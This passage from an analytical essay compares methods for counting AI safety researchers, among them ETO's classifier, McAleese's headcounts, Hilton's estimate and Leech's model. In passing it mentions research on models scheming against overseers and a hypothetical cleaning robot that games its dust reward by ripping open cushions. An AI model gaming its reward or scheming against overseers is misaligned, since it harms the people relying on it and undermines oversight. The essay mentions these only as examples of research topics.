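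Some of ETO's exclusions affect people who worry about catastrophe. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas, and its annotators are less likely to accept public policy research or papers that mainly reframe a problem. It also excludes work on indirect effects, such as how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments. *Mind the Gap!* credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with setting the field's technical agenda, but ETO would probably exclude that paper as an agenda. Even a very broad definition can therefore miss work central to the narrower field.

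### How the classifier works

To apply its definition, ETO collected AI articles that might concern safety, including some from relevant conferences and workshops. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of them and labelled each one as relevant or not. Other Georgetown researchers, also working from a written definition, independently labelled 256 of the same articles, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time.

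ETO then added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 simple rules, known as labelling functions, to label articles automatically. One rule might label an article "safety" if its abstract contains the phrase "adversarial example". Sixty-nine of the rules used words, venues or dates, and the other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules whose labels were correct at least 74% of the time on a set of articles reserved for development.

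About five rules applied to each article on average, and they sometimes conflicted. ETO combined the rules' results into rough labels, trained a statistical model on those labels, and checked the model's output against articles that staff had labelled by hand. It then ran the model over the English-language AI articles in its database, which holds more than 280 million scholarly works of all kinds. An article counts towards the total only if a separate classifier has also identified it as about AI.

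### Precision and recall

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and researchers measure them separately. Precision is the share of flagged papers that really are on the topic. Recall is the share of all papers on the topic that the classifier flags. Low precision inflates a count, while low recall shrinks it, so someone who knows both can correct the total:

true number = flagged papers × precision ÷ recall

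Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 18,667 papers, with 75% precision and 70% recall. About 14,000 of the flagged papers are really about safety (18,667 × 0.75). These are 70% of all safety papers, so the total is about 20,000 (14,000 ÷ 0.70).

ETO reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Correcting for both would reduce any total by about 8%. The two kinds of error largely cancel out, so the total could be about right even though more than a quarter of the papers counted don't belong there. The errors matter more when the list is used to find individual safety researchers.

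The correction also assumes that the test articles resemble the rest of the literature, which they don't. ETO's published scores imply that about 30% of its test articles were about safety, because ETO had sought out likely candidates. In 1,000 such articles, a classifier with ETO's scores would find about 240 of the 300 safety articles and wrongly flag about 90 of the other 700, so about 73% of its flags would be correct. If only 30 articles in 1,000 were about safety, the same error rates would produce 24 correct flags and about 125 wrong ones, so only about 16% would be correct.

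ETO's classifier must make mistakes less often than that across all AI articles, since it would otherwise flag about 15% of them, and it flags only about 3%. Ordinary AI papers are presumably easier to reject than the borderline ones in the test. Still, the classifier's precision across the whole literature could be well above or below 73%. Checking a random sample of a few hundred flagged articles by hand would give a much better estimate.

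### What the content counts find

ETO's totals have risen with each edition. *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and the next edition's total was about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. In the latest data, for 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. For AI as a whole, ETO lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million. By this measure, safety makes up about 3% of AI research, compared with about 2% in the previous edition.

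Each total covers six years, five of which overlap with the previous total, so the increase of about 11,000 is roughly the number of articles from 2024 minus the number from 2018, plus the effect of any changes to the underlying data. ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be substantially incomplete. The data also has limited coverage of Chinese journals and excludes research that companies or armed forces never publish.

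Other content counts cover only leading conferences. All of them used language models to classify papers, though *Mind the Gap!* searched for keywords first.

| Count | Literature covered | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% |
| *Whose Safety?* | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
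| *Mind the Gap!* | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |

The similar percentages are mostly a coincidence. ETO counts research on bias, explainability and noisy data as safety research, and *Whose Safety?* leaves much of it out. ETO's share is still no higher, because its total includes far more applied research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine alone. At the ten conferences in *Whose Safety?*, ETO's definition would probably give a much higher share than 3.1%.

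The averages also don't show how quickly the share of safety papers grew. In *Whose Safety?*, it rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 6.1% for 2025 and 8.3% for 2026. The close agreement for 2025 is more informative than the similar averages, because both counts used fairly narrow definitions and their conferences overlap.

*Whose Safety?* describes its definitions as its main design decision, since its models don't learn from the data what counts as safety. Those definitions affect its finding that only 8 of its 2,182 safety papers mention race, which it uses to argue that the field ignores harm to Black people. It assigned each paper to exactly one category and placed discrimination under ethics, so papers about racial harm had little chance of counting as safety. Its other evidence depends less on that choice. Of 254 papers focused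 on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

### What a keyword search gathers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. In November 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". This produced 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added another 117. After reading them, they kept 383, about one in seven.

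The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some of its labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI system would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology.

Their choice of keywords makes this result less surprising. "Robust" has long been a standard term in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for it will find many papers about noise and outliers. "Align" also has other technical meanings. When Arb Research, a research consultancy, searched preprints for "alignment", it had to remove papers about matching up sequences. The review shows that researchers have done a lot of work under a broad meaning of safety, but it is weaker evidence about how the field divides its effort,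 partly because it left out forum posts and most preprints.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also rejected papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI. So their count depends partly on the motivation stated in each paper, not on what researchers privately care about. It would leave out a researcher who solves the same problem as an included paper but presents the work as a matter of accuracy.

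### Estimating effort by research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the field into about 70 research agendas, such as unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a trained model). It estimates the effort going into many of these agendas as a range of full-time equivalents.

Arb defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. Although "intended" suggests a test of motive, Arb found most of the work by subject matter and reputation. It collected preprints that mention "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability", all papers by about 120 known safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, and links from several newsletters. A language model filtered more than 3,000 candidates, then people checked and reclassified the results. A paper by one of the 120 researchers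 becomes a candidate whatever words it uses, but this method may miss an outsider's paper on the same problem.

The final list has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before. Arb Research attributes the increase partly to a more thorough search and estimates that the field is growing by only about 20% a year. The review excludes policy, misuse and several other areas, and Arb spent only about two hours on each entry. A commenter whose organisation appears in the review reported that three of the organisation's papers were listed under invented titles, although the links led to real work.

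The estimates of effort are very rough. Arb gives 10–50 FTE for unlearning, 30–60 for testing whether models scheme against their overseers, and more than 100 for attacking models to find their weaknesses. Arb describes its methods but doesn't explain how it reached these figures. Of its 12 agendas for evaluating models, the 10 with both a lower and an upper limit total 161–490 FTE. This range may be too high, because people can appear under several agendas and Arb doesn't say whether it divided their time between them.

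A single broad agenda can also make up much of the total. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTE "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. Most AI companies do this before releasing a product. The estimate is nearly half of McAleese's figure of 1,100 for the entire field.

Arb also labels many agendas with a version of Ngo's grid but changes the meaning of one axis. Ngo uses "worst case" to mean a model's worst behaviour, while Arb uses it to mean a world in which alignment is extremely difficult, where models seek power and hide it well. A project to prevent rare but simple failures would be near the worst-case end for Ngo and the optimistic end for Arb, so totals based on the two versions wouldn't be comparable.

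### Turning papers into people

Someone with only a count of papers can still estimate the number of people behind them. Multiplying papers by the average number of authors gives the number of author credits, and dividing by the average number of papers per author removes the repetition. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a field publishes 18,000 papers in a year, with five authors per paper and 1.5 papers per author:

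18,000 × 5 ÷ 1.5 = 60,000 people

If each of them spends a tenth of the year on this research, the field has 6,000 FTE.

The number of people is the more reliable part of this calculation. *Mind the Gap!* found 20,690 authors for 6,442 papers on safety and ethics, or 3.2 per paper, and the invented figures give a similar 3.3. But most of these authors had only a passing connection with the subject, as just 22% had written two or more of the papers. Among the 9,634 who had published only on safety, 1,233 had more than one paper, so requiring a second paper would reduce that group by 87%. This rule would exclude newcomers, as well as people who had written one paper on safety and another on ethics, whom *Mind the Gap!* counts separately.

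None of these content counts measures how authors divide their time, so converting papers into FTE relies mostly on guesswork about the share of the year spent on safety. If the 60,000 people in the example spent 2% of the year on it, they would amount to 1,200 FTE, close to McAleese's figure for the staff of safety organisations. At 25%, they would amount to 15,000.

One way to check the answer is to calculate how much labour it implies per paper. In the example, 6,000 FTE and 18,000 papers work out to four months of one person's time per paper, shared among five authors. At 2% the figure is about three and a half weeks, which seems too little for most research, and at 25% it is ten months. Asking a sample of authors how long their last paper took would narrow the range considerably, and would be easier than asking why they wrote it.

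## Counting the staff of safety organisations

Most headcounts of the field use the affiliation proxy, which counts people by their employer, whatever their motive or subject matter. The method is popular because organisations publish staff lists, while hardly anyone publishes their motives. It often works because people who take a job at a charity set up to prevent an AI catastrophe probably want to prevent one and probably work on relevant topics, so both criteria would include them. The proxy is less accurate for employers that do several kinds of work, and it misses anyone who does safety research elsewhere.

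### How McAleese counted

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese searched for organisations with Google Search and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. McAleese estimated the full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, and calls the final figure "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organisations with 629 FTE. Three of them have closed, which leaves 604 active FTE in 2025. A second list, of policy, governance and advocacy organisations, adds about 500 FTE and brings the total to about 1,100.

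The technical figure differs between copies of McAleese's post. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTE, and McAleese removed the duplicate. The corrected post on LessWrong has a single row of 30, but the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum still has both rows and a total of 620. The LessWrong table still shows the old sum of 645, although its rows add up to 629. These errors change the total by only a few per cent, much less than the uncertainty in the rows themselves.

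Team pages don't help much with the big AI companies, where most staff work on other things. For these companies, McAleese relied on research agendas and papers, and included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. This method counts researchers by subject matter, since it doesn't depend on why they study the inside of models.

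The 2022 count combined even more rules. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* defines AI safety by its purpose, but McAleese couldn't observe purposes and instead counted people by employer, topic and forum posts. For OpenAI, McAleese sorted publications by hand and counted everyone who had written one related to safety. For DeepMind, the count included everyone who had written a paper that the company had tagged as safety. McAleese also added 80 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum and didn't work for any listed organisation.

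That total was 277 technical researchers and 86 others, which McAleese rounded up to 300 and 100. The technical figure had a range of 99 to 558, found by adding up the rows' lower limits and then their upper limits. A range that wide makes sense only if all the rows are wrong in the same direction. Too generous a rule for who counts would raise every row, whereas mistakes in reading team pages would mostly cancel out.

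### What is in the table

The largest technical employer in the 2025 table is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTE. McAleese gives Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, the interpretability company Goodfire 29 and OpenAI 15. A count by subject matter would probably include most of Goodfire's researchers, but a count by motive would require knowing why they work there.

University groups make up roughly 130 of the 604 FTE, and most of these rows are named after a professor. David Krueger's group has 15, David Bau's has 12, and Sharon Li's and Yaodong Yang's have 10 each. A professor's group is easy to find online, but its members may have joined for different reasons. A doctoral student might have chosen a supervisor for their expertise in language models, then written a thesis on making the models cheaper to run. That student would not qualify by motive or by subject matter, but might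 still be included in a count of the group's staff.

The table lists 20 FTE at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, more than at OpenAI. Almost any list of safety organisations would include the centre because of its name, but "AI safety" can mean the reliability of aircraft software as well as the control of superhuman machines, so the name doesn't show which its researchers work on. If they mainly work on that kind of reliability, the intent criterion would remove all 20, while a broad content criterion such as ETO's would keep them.

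Other rows cover organisations that largely train or host researchers. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, has 20 FTE, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, has 18. Such places make it easy to count someone twice. When McAleese compiled the 2022 figures, a reader pointed out that several leading Alignment Forum authors already appeared under their employers. McAleese then checked authors from a period of about six months one by one and arrived at the figure of 80.

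The table also gives each organisation a single research category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTE fall under interpretability, and they make up a third of the 122 in that category. All 30 of DeepMind's fall under "misc technical AI safety research", even though McAleese counted its interpretability team. A category's total is therefore the combined size of the organisations assigned to it, which can be very different from the number of people who work on the topic.

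### Corrections from people who work there

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had really counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Plenty of safety research happens at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, especially universities. The researcher accepted that some staff at safety organisations do other work, but expected that the count had missed more people than it had wrongly included.

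McAleese agreed that the count would miss someone who calls themselves a language-model researcher and divides their time between testing models on benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. The objector replied that it would also miss some academics who work almost entirely on AI safety without calling it that. McAleese suggested adding an "other" category, as the 2022 count had done.

The same researcher thought the list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly use the safety label, and perhaps some American "responsible AI" initiatives. The list also gave the researcher's own centre 10 FTE, when the true figure was about 18. Counting the people on the centre's website wouldn't have given the right figure, because some of them don't work on safety.

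An academic at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, complained that McAleese had counted too many of its staff. McAleese's non-technical list has 25 FTE at the centre, which also studies the ethics of AI and its place in the humanities. The academic guessed that about a quarter of the work was relevant to the governance of transformative AI, which would be about six FTE, and expected similar overcounts at other broad institutes. McAleese replied that the figures already allowed for the share of staff who focused on safety, but might be too high in some cases.

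Comparing the 2022 and 2025 posts shows how unstable these rows are:

| Organisation | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate | Readers' figure, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, technical | 15 | 40 | – |
| Google DeepMind, technical | 20 | 30 | over 40 |
| OpenAI, technical | 20 | 15 | – |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | 10 | about 18 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 4 | 25 | about 6 |

If the Leverhulme Centre's own academic is right, the centre grew from about four relevant people to about six in three years, and nearly all of the sixfold increase in its count came from including more of its staff. The count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI fell by more than half, but the drop is much smaller if the figure of 18 is correct.

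Both kinds of error can be put into the formula for correcting a classifier. Here precision is the share of the counted staff who meet the criterion, and recall is the share of all the people who meet it who work for listed organisations. In Riedel and Deibel's database, which requires a safety motive, 50 of the 82 technical papers from 2020 came from organisations they had listed. If people were distributed like papers, recall would be about 61%. Suppose that 80% of McAleese's 604 FTE have the motive:

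604 × 0.80 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 790

If only 60% of them had it, the answer would be about 590, close to the original figure, because the errors cancel when precision equals recall. Riedel and Deibel didn't search thoroughly outside their listed organisations, so recall could be lower and both answers higher. A researcher could get a decent estimate of precision by asking a random sample of 100 people from McAleese's organisations what they work on and why. Recall is harder to measure because it requires finding people who aren't on any list.

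Another reader estimated the undercount from changes in McAleese's figures. The 2022 post put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the 2025 post puts it at over 100. The reader suspected that each new edition adds people who had already been in the field for years, and that the true number for 2025 is therefore 50–100% higher than the published figure, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTE.

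McAleese gave two other reasons for the higher figures. The new list includes more organisations, and the new model assumes that each one had its present staff from the day it was founded, which puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. The old model assumed steady growth from a small start. The revisions are therefore weaker evidence of an undercount than they appear, although the longer list does suggest that the old one was missing people.

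### How much of the growth is real

The technical total rose from 277 to 604, a factor of 2.2. But the 2022 figure included the 80 Alignment Forum authors, and the 2025 table has no equivalent row. Without them, the staff of listed organisations rose from 197 to 604, a factor of 3.1.

Some of that increase comes from a better search. About 135 of the 2025 FTE are at organisations that, by McAleese's founding dates, existed in 2022 but had no row in the earlier table. The Stanford centre, founded in 2018, is one of them. Some of the people at these organisations may have been among the 80 forum authors, so subtracting all 135 would overcorrect.

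The estimated growth rate also depends on the model. The 2022 post estimated that the number of technical researchers was growing by 28% a year, while the 2025 post estimated 21%. Giving every organisation its full staff from its first day raises the early figures, which makes later growth look slower. A reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI then. The new model gives about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. The field has almost certainly grown a lot since 2022, but these two posts can't show whether its growth has slowed.

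### How 80,000 Hours reached 400

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. This figure, which 80,000 Hours used to give, is an average of counts that follow different rules.

Hilton's rules were stricter than McAleese's. Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety or on AI strategy and governance, but only for the time they spent on potentially existential risks. The rules excluded people still training for such work, whereas McAleese's 80 forum authors included students and participants in training programmes. They also excluded engineers who built AI systems that might be useful for safety research but weren't mainly designed for it. Work on other AI risks didn't count, even if it might indirectly help with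 existential ones, nor did efforts to prevent war between great powers.

These rules are close to the intent criterion, though they ask what the work is for and don't require every employee to care about it. Hilton applied them to three existing sources. One was AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field. Another was a model by the researcher Gavin Leech that also includes a share of academic computer science, chosen for its relevance. The third was McAleese's 2022 count. Hilton adjusted the last two to fit the rules, and gave a mean and a 90% range for each method:

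| Source | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's model | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the means with a geometric mean, which multiplies three numbers and takes the cube root. It suits estimates that differ by large factors, because one high figure affects it less than an ordinary average. For technical research:

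∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

The same calculation gives about 107 people for governance and strategy, which brings the total to 419, or "around 400". About three quarters of them do technical work, as Hilton reported.

The 580 is high because Leech's model includes academics whose work is relevant. Without the 580, the technical figure is √(196 × 267), or about 229, and the total is about 340. Roughly a fifth of the published total therefore comes from including a method that counts people partly by the content of their work. The 580 isn't purely a count by content, because Hilton adjusted Leech's proportions to fit the rules, but that adjustment was a matter of judgement.

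Averaging reduces error when several estimates measure the same quantity but have different errors. If one estimate leaves out academics who work under other labels and another includes some of them, the average doesn't correspond to any defined group. Two totals, one with these academics and one without, would have been clearer.

A reader of McAleese's 2022 post had found that AI Watch was missing several organisations, including Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Hilton acknowledged that gaps like these could make the figure too low, and that duplicates and people who had left the field could make it too high. Hilton also used McAleese's count as one of the three sources, so their agreement on 400 is poor evidence that either is right.

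Hilton separately estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as office manager, with a 90% range of 2 to 2,357. Adding them would triple the total, so a published figure of 400 or 1,200 could describe the same organisations in the same month, depending on whether it includes these roles.

80,000 Hours had given a figure of 300 until December 2022. Hilton described the change as a better estimate, with no notable change in the number of researchers, so a chart of both figures would wrongly suggest that the field had grown by a third. Hilton had spent about two days on the new estimate and thought that more work wouldn't change anyone's decisions, because a field of 300 or 400 people is highly neglected. That seems right for an error of a third, but a change of criterion can move the total much further, and an estimate of several thousand might change a funder's or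 job-seeker's decision.

### Current figures

80,000 Hours now prefers an estimate of "a few thousand people" to McAleese's 1,100, arguing that McAleese included only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. The objection is reasonable, but McAleese's list also includes DeepMind, Goodfire and 50 full-time-equivalent staff at the European AI Office, which is a regulator.

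80,000 Hours also describes the 1,100 as people working on existential risks from AI, although the original count was by employer, not by aim. McAleese told a reader that the technical organisations cover misuse, jailbreaks and robustness as well as misalignment, and some of that work has little to do with existential risk. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it reached its estimate of a few thousand, so it is hard to tell whether the extra people work at other organisations, on other topics, or both.

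*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, in 80,000 Hours' career guide, gives a narrower figure of "probably around 1,000" people working on AI alignment and control, and says that many other risks from AI have only tens of people working on them. That estimate is compatible with the figure of a few thousand if the rest work on areas such as governance and misuse, but 80,000 Hours gives no breakdown to confirm this.

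The most recent headcount covers only companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of Olson's column, reports her figure of roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. That figure includes about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

A few months earlier, McAleese had counted 85 technical FTE at the first three companies, plus 20 on governance at OpenAI and DeepMind. McAleese's two rows for OpenAI add up to 25, an eighth of the newer figure. OpenAI may have hired more safety staff since then, but a broader definition probably explains most of the gap. Mentat notes that the column leaves "safety" roles undefined, and that alignment research, attacking models to find weaknesses, handling abuse by users and policy are different jobs. Replacing McAleese's 105 with 373 would raise the total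 for the field from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. If the companies published staff numbers for each of these jobs, readers could at least see which jobs a total included.

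## Safety-relevant research by people with other aims

Lists of safety organisations leave out people who do relevant work elsewhere and for other reasons. A roboticist who never thinks about catastrophe might want machines to learn by watching people because writing detailed instructions is tedious. This roboticist counts as a safety researcher under the content criterion but not under the intent criterion. How much the omission matters depends on how often such work helps people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

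### Methods that safety researchers borrowed

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it with a score for how well it does. Somebody has to write the scoring rule, and simple rules go wrong. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher quoted in the discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, describes a cleaning robot that scores points for reducing dust. It might throw away dusty valuables or rip open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside.

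Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to the reward behind it. For example, a driver might be able to get home in 10 minutes past a school, where 20 children are crossing, or in 14 minutes by an empty road. If passing each child bothers the driver as much as w extra minutes of driving, the school route is as bad as a drive of 10 + 20w minutes. A driver who takes the empty road must have a w above 0.2. Observing more choices narrows the range, and the system can then use what it has learned to plan new journeys. It can still be wrong about the reason, since a driver who hates speed bumps might take the same road.

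Engineers wanted inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a goal from behaviour, because it is often easier to show a machine what to do than to write a good scoring rule. The method matters for safety because a very capable system with a badly written goal could do enormous damage. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, helped develop it around 2000 and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Russell and colleagues extended it to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine share the person's goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine does best by watching, asking and accepting correction. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview, lists improving this method among the centre's approaches.

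Adversarial training has a similar history. It defends a model against inputs altered to fool it, such as the stop sign with stickers. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change that does the most damage, and the model then trains on the altered image with the correct label. In symbols, training looks for the settings θ that minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

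where x is an image, y is its correct label, L measures the model's error and ε limits the size of the change. A carmaker would want this whether or not it worried about superhuman AI.

In the 2020 essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the researcher Gavin Leech links adversarial training to debate, where each AI system looks for flaws in the other's case. The resemblance is fairly loose, because a debater searches for arguments rather than altered pixels. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, used adversarial training more directly in 2022, when it trained a filter to catch story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, using examples that people had written to get past the filter.

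Riedel and Deibel left most research on adversarial examples out of their database because of the researchers' motives. Yet *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research at three leading conferences from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it in 2023. A strict rule about motive would probably have excluded a large share of the safety papers from 2020 to 2022.

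Another of Leech's examples is TAMER (2009), in which a person watches a program play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and picks the moves it expects the person to like. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a related method, an early form of RLHF, that trained systems on people's comparisons of short video clips.

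These examples show that researchers with other aims can produce work that helps with safety, but not how often they do. People picked the examples out in hindsight from an enormous literature, and safety researchers might have invented the same tools if nobody else had.

### Leech's argument

Leech wanted to know how much work of this kind existed. The essay separates "EA safety" from everything else. EA stands for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took up AI risk early, and EA safety covers the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, dedicated institutes and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of EA safety work takes place at universities, and Leech leaves that third out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice. The boundary is therefore closer to the intent criterion than to a division by employer.

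Leech argues as follows:

1. EA safety is small, even compared with a single academic subfield.
2. Some capabilities research is also short-term safety research, meaning work on the safety of existing systems.
3. Some short-term safety research also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities.
4. AI safety is therefore less neglected than the usual figures imply.
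5. On present trends, academia may eventually do far more safety research than EA safety does.

There is little doubt that EA safety is small compared with academic AI research. The longest of Leech's lists had 778 names, while by a rough estimate 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI.

The overlap between capabilities and short-term safety is fairly clear. If noise reliably breaks a system, fixing that weakness makes the system safer and more capable. Leech's other example is transparency, which gives people more direct access to what a system has learned. It was popular among academics and a core part of 6 of the 11 alignment proposals in a summary Leech cites.

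The link between short-term and long-term safety is much more controversial. Leech relies on the weak claim that at least some work on current systems will carry over to AGI. An even weaker version includes indirect help, such as persuading other researchers that the problem exists. Leech had found it useful, when talking to sceptical specialists, to have a list of AI systems that exploited loopholes in their goals. But Leech accepts that if short-term and long-term safety are different kinds of problem, most academic work could have almost no relevance.

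Leech's essay defines AI safety as anything that helps solve the problem of controlling AGI. This is the effect criterion, although the model estimates the effect from subject matter. Someone could agree with Leech about what every academic studies and still reject the total because they disagree about how much that work helps.

### The model

Leech estimates the share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety:

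relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research that is about capabilities.
- S is the share that is about short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety.

C × CS × SL covers capabilities research that helps with short-term safety and, through it, with long-term safety. S × SL covers research on short-term safety itself. Multiplying the relevant share by the number of academics gives the size of the hidden field. Leech then applies a deliberately harsh discount, treating a unit of this adjacent work as 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed at AGI.

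This example applies the model to 90,000 academics, using invented values of C = 0.8, S = 0.05, CS = 0.05 and SL = 0.1.

(0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.004 + 0.005 = 0.009

This share of 90,000 is 810 people, which the discount reduces to the equivalent of 162. Since the inputs are shares of research, 810 is closer to a number of full-time equivalents than to a headcount, and could represent 8,100 academics whose work is one-tenth relevant.

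SL appears in both halves of the formula, so it can be taken outside the brackets:

relevant share = SL × (C × CS + S)

With the values above, the part in brackets is 0.09, or 8,100 of the 90,000 academics. The result is therefore always 8,100 × SL, and doubling SL doubles it:

| SL | Relevant academics | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 162 | about 32 |
| 0.05 | 405 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 810 | 162 |
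| 0.3 | 2,430 | 486 |

The number of academics matters much less. With SL at 0.1, an increase from 84,000 to 103,000 academics raises the undiscounted total only from 756 to 927, so a better census of computer science departments would hardly help. People who disagree about the total mostly disagree about SL, which nobody has measured.

Leech relies on the overlap parameters to reflect whether people are really trying to solve the problem, but concedes that this "might not be apt". It is also easy to discount the same work twice, by setting SL low because academics have other aims and then taking off 80% for the same reason.

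The model is otherwise conservative. It leaves out industry, non-technical research and the academic centres best known for AI safety. It also omits academia's advantages, such as its supply of senior researchers who can train newcomers. A reader who helped introduce AI into hospital radiology departments thought the model missed a great deal by leaving out industry. The reader's team had to build extra models to spot unusual images and check that each scan showed the right body part. Companies have to deal with this kind of unreliability whatever they think about AGI.

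Leech had high confidence that the academic contribution was notable but low confidence in the estimates, and later wrote, "I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." That seems about right for the claim that the contribution is greater than zero, but the stronger claim, that it is at least of the same order as EA safety's, depends on the numbers. With the invented values, the discounted total matches the roughly 110 researchers in one of Leech's lists only if SL is about 0.07. Hilton's adaptation of the model for 80,000 Hours has the same uncertainty, which helps explain its very wide range.

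### Replies about focus and neglectedness

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that adjacent work deserved a larger discount. Leech's own examples seemed to support this. The essay lists nine academic contributions from about two decades, then names two pieces of EA safety work from 2019 alone that Leech considered more significant than any of them. Leech replied that the nine didn't come from a systematic search, and that someone who knew more about AI could presumably find many more.

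Shlegeris also guessed that EA safety does about 70% of the work when weighted by its value. Whether that implies a discount much bigger than 80% depends on the size of the adjacent field. If 110 motivated researchers produce 70% of the value, everyone else produces as much as about 47 more would (110 × 30 ÷ 70). If everyone else means the 810 academics in the example, each produces about 6% as much value as a motivated researcher, a discount of 94%. If there are only 162 of them, each produces 29% as much, a discount of 71%.

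Either way, the field would have the equivalent of 157 motivated researchers instead of 110, which lowers its neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale by about 0.3 points. Leech's approach leaves 162 after the discount, which would bring the total to 272 and lower the score by about 0.8 points. Both changes are small compared with the two-point effect of a tenfold change in field size.

Other replies suggest why aims might matter so much. One commenter discussed formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. Academics have adapted these methods to neural networks, but nobody has a precise specification for "doesn't manipulate us". Research on the proofs is on a relevant topic, but safety most needs the specification. Someone who cared mainly about the risk might work on that first, even if it took years to produce a publishable result.

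Vojta, another commenter, asked how much less useful a person's work would be if they chose a relevant topic without knowing about catastrophic risk. The answer might be 10% less, but Vojta wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. The 810 academics in the example would then be equivalent to 729 researchers who knew about the risk, or to about 16. Vojta thought a large penalty would be a reason to persuade more academics to care about the risk rather than ignore academia.

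A total can also hide gaps. One reader pointed out that some parts of safety research can replace each other, so neglecting one matters little, but others are all necessary. A system that resists every attack but pursues the wrong goal is still dangerous, so 1,000 extra people working on robustness wouldn't make up for having nobody work on goals.

The commenter who compared AI safety with animal welfare agreed with Leech's first three steps, apart from the size of the overlaps, and accepted that the conclusion about neglectedness was literally true. The commenter's objection was that the same could be said of almost any field. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours similarly argued that indirect work should lower AI safety's ranking only if AI safety receives more of it than other problems do. If indirect work tripled the effort on every problem, their ranking wouldn't change. Todd expected the effect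 to be bigger for causes that look very small, so AI safety might fall relative to climate change but perhaps not relative to other very small fields.

Leech accepted the point about rankings but thought the absolute number still mattered, since safety researchers need to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join them. That is a good reason to estimate the size of the hidden field even for someone who isn't comparing causes. Leech didn't expect the number to change AI safety's priority, because investment in capabilities was so much larger.

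### Judging work by motivation or by content

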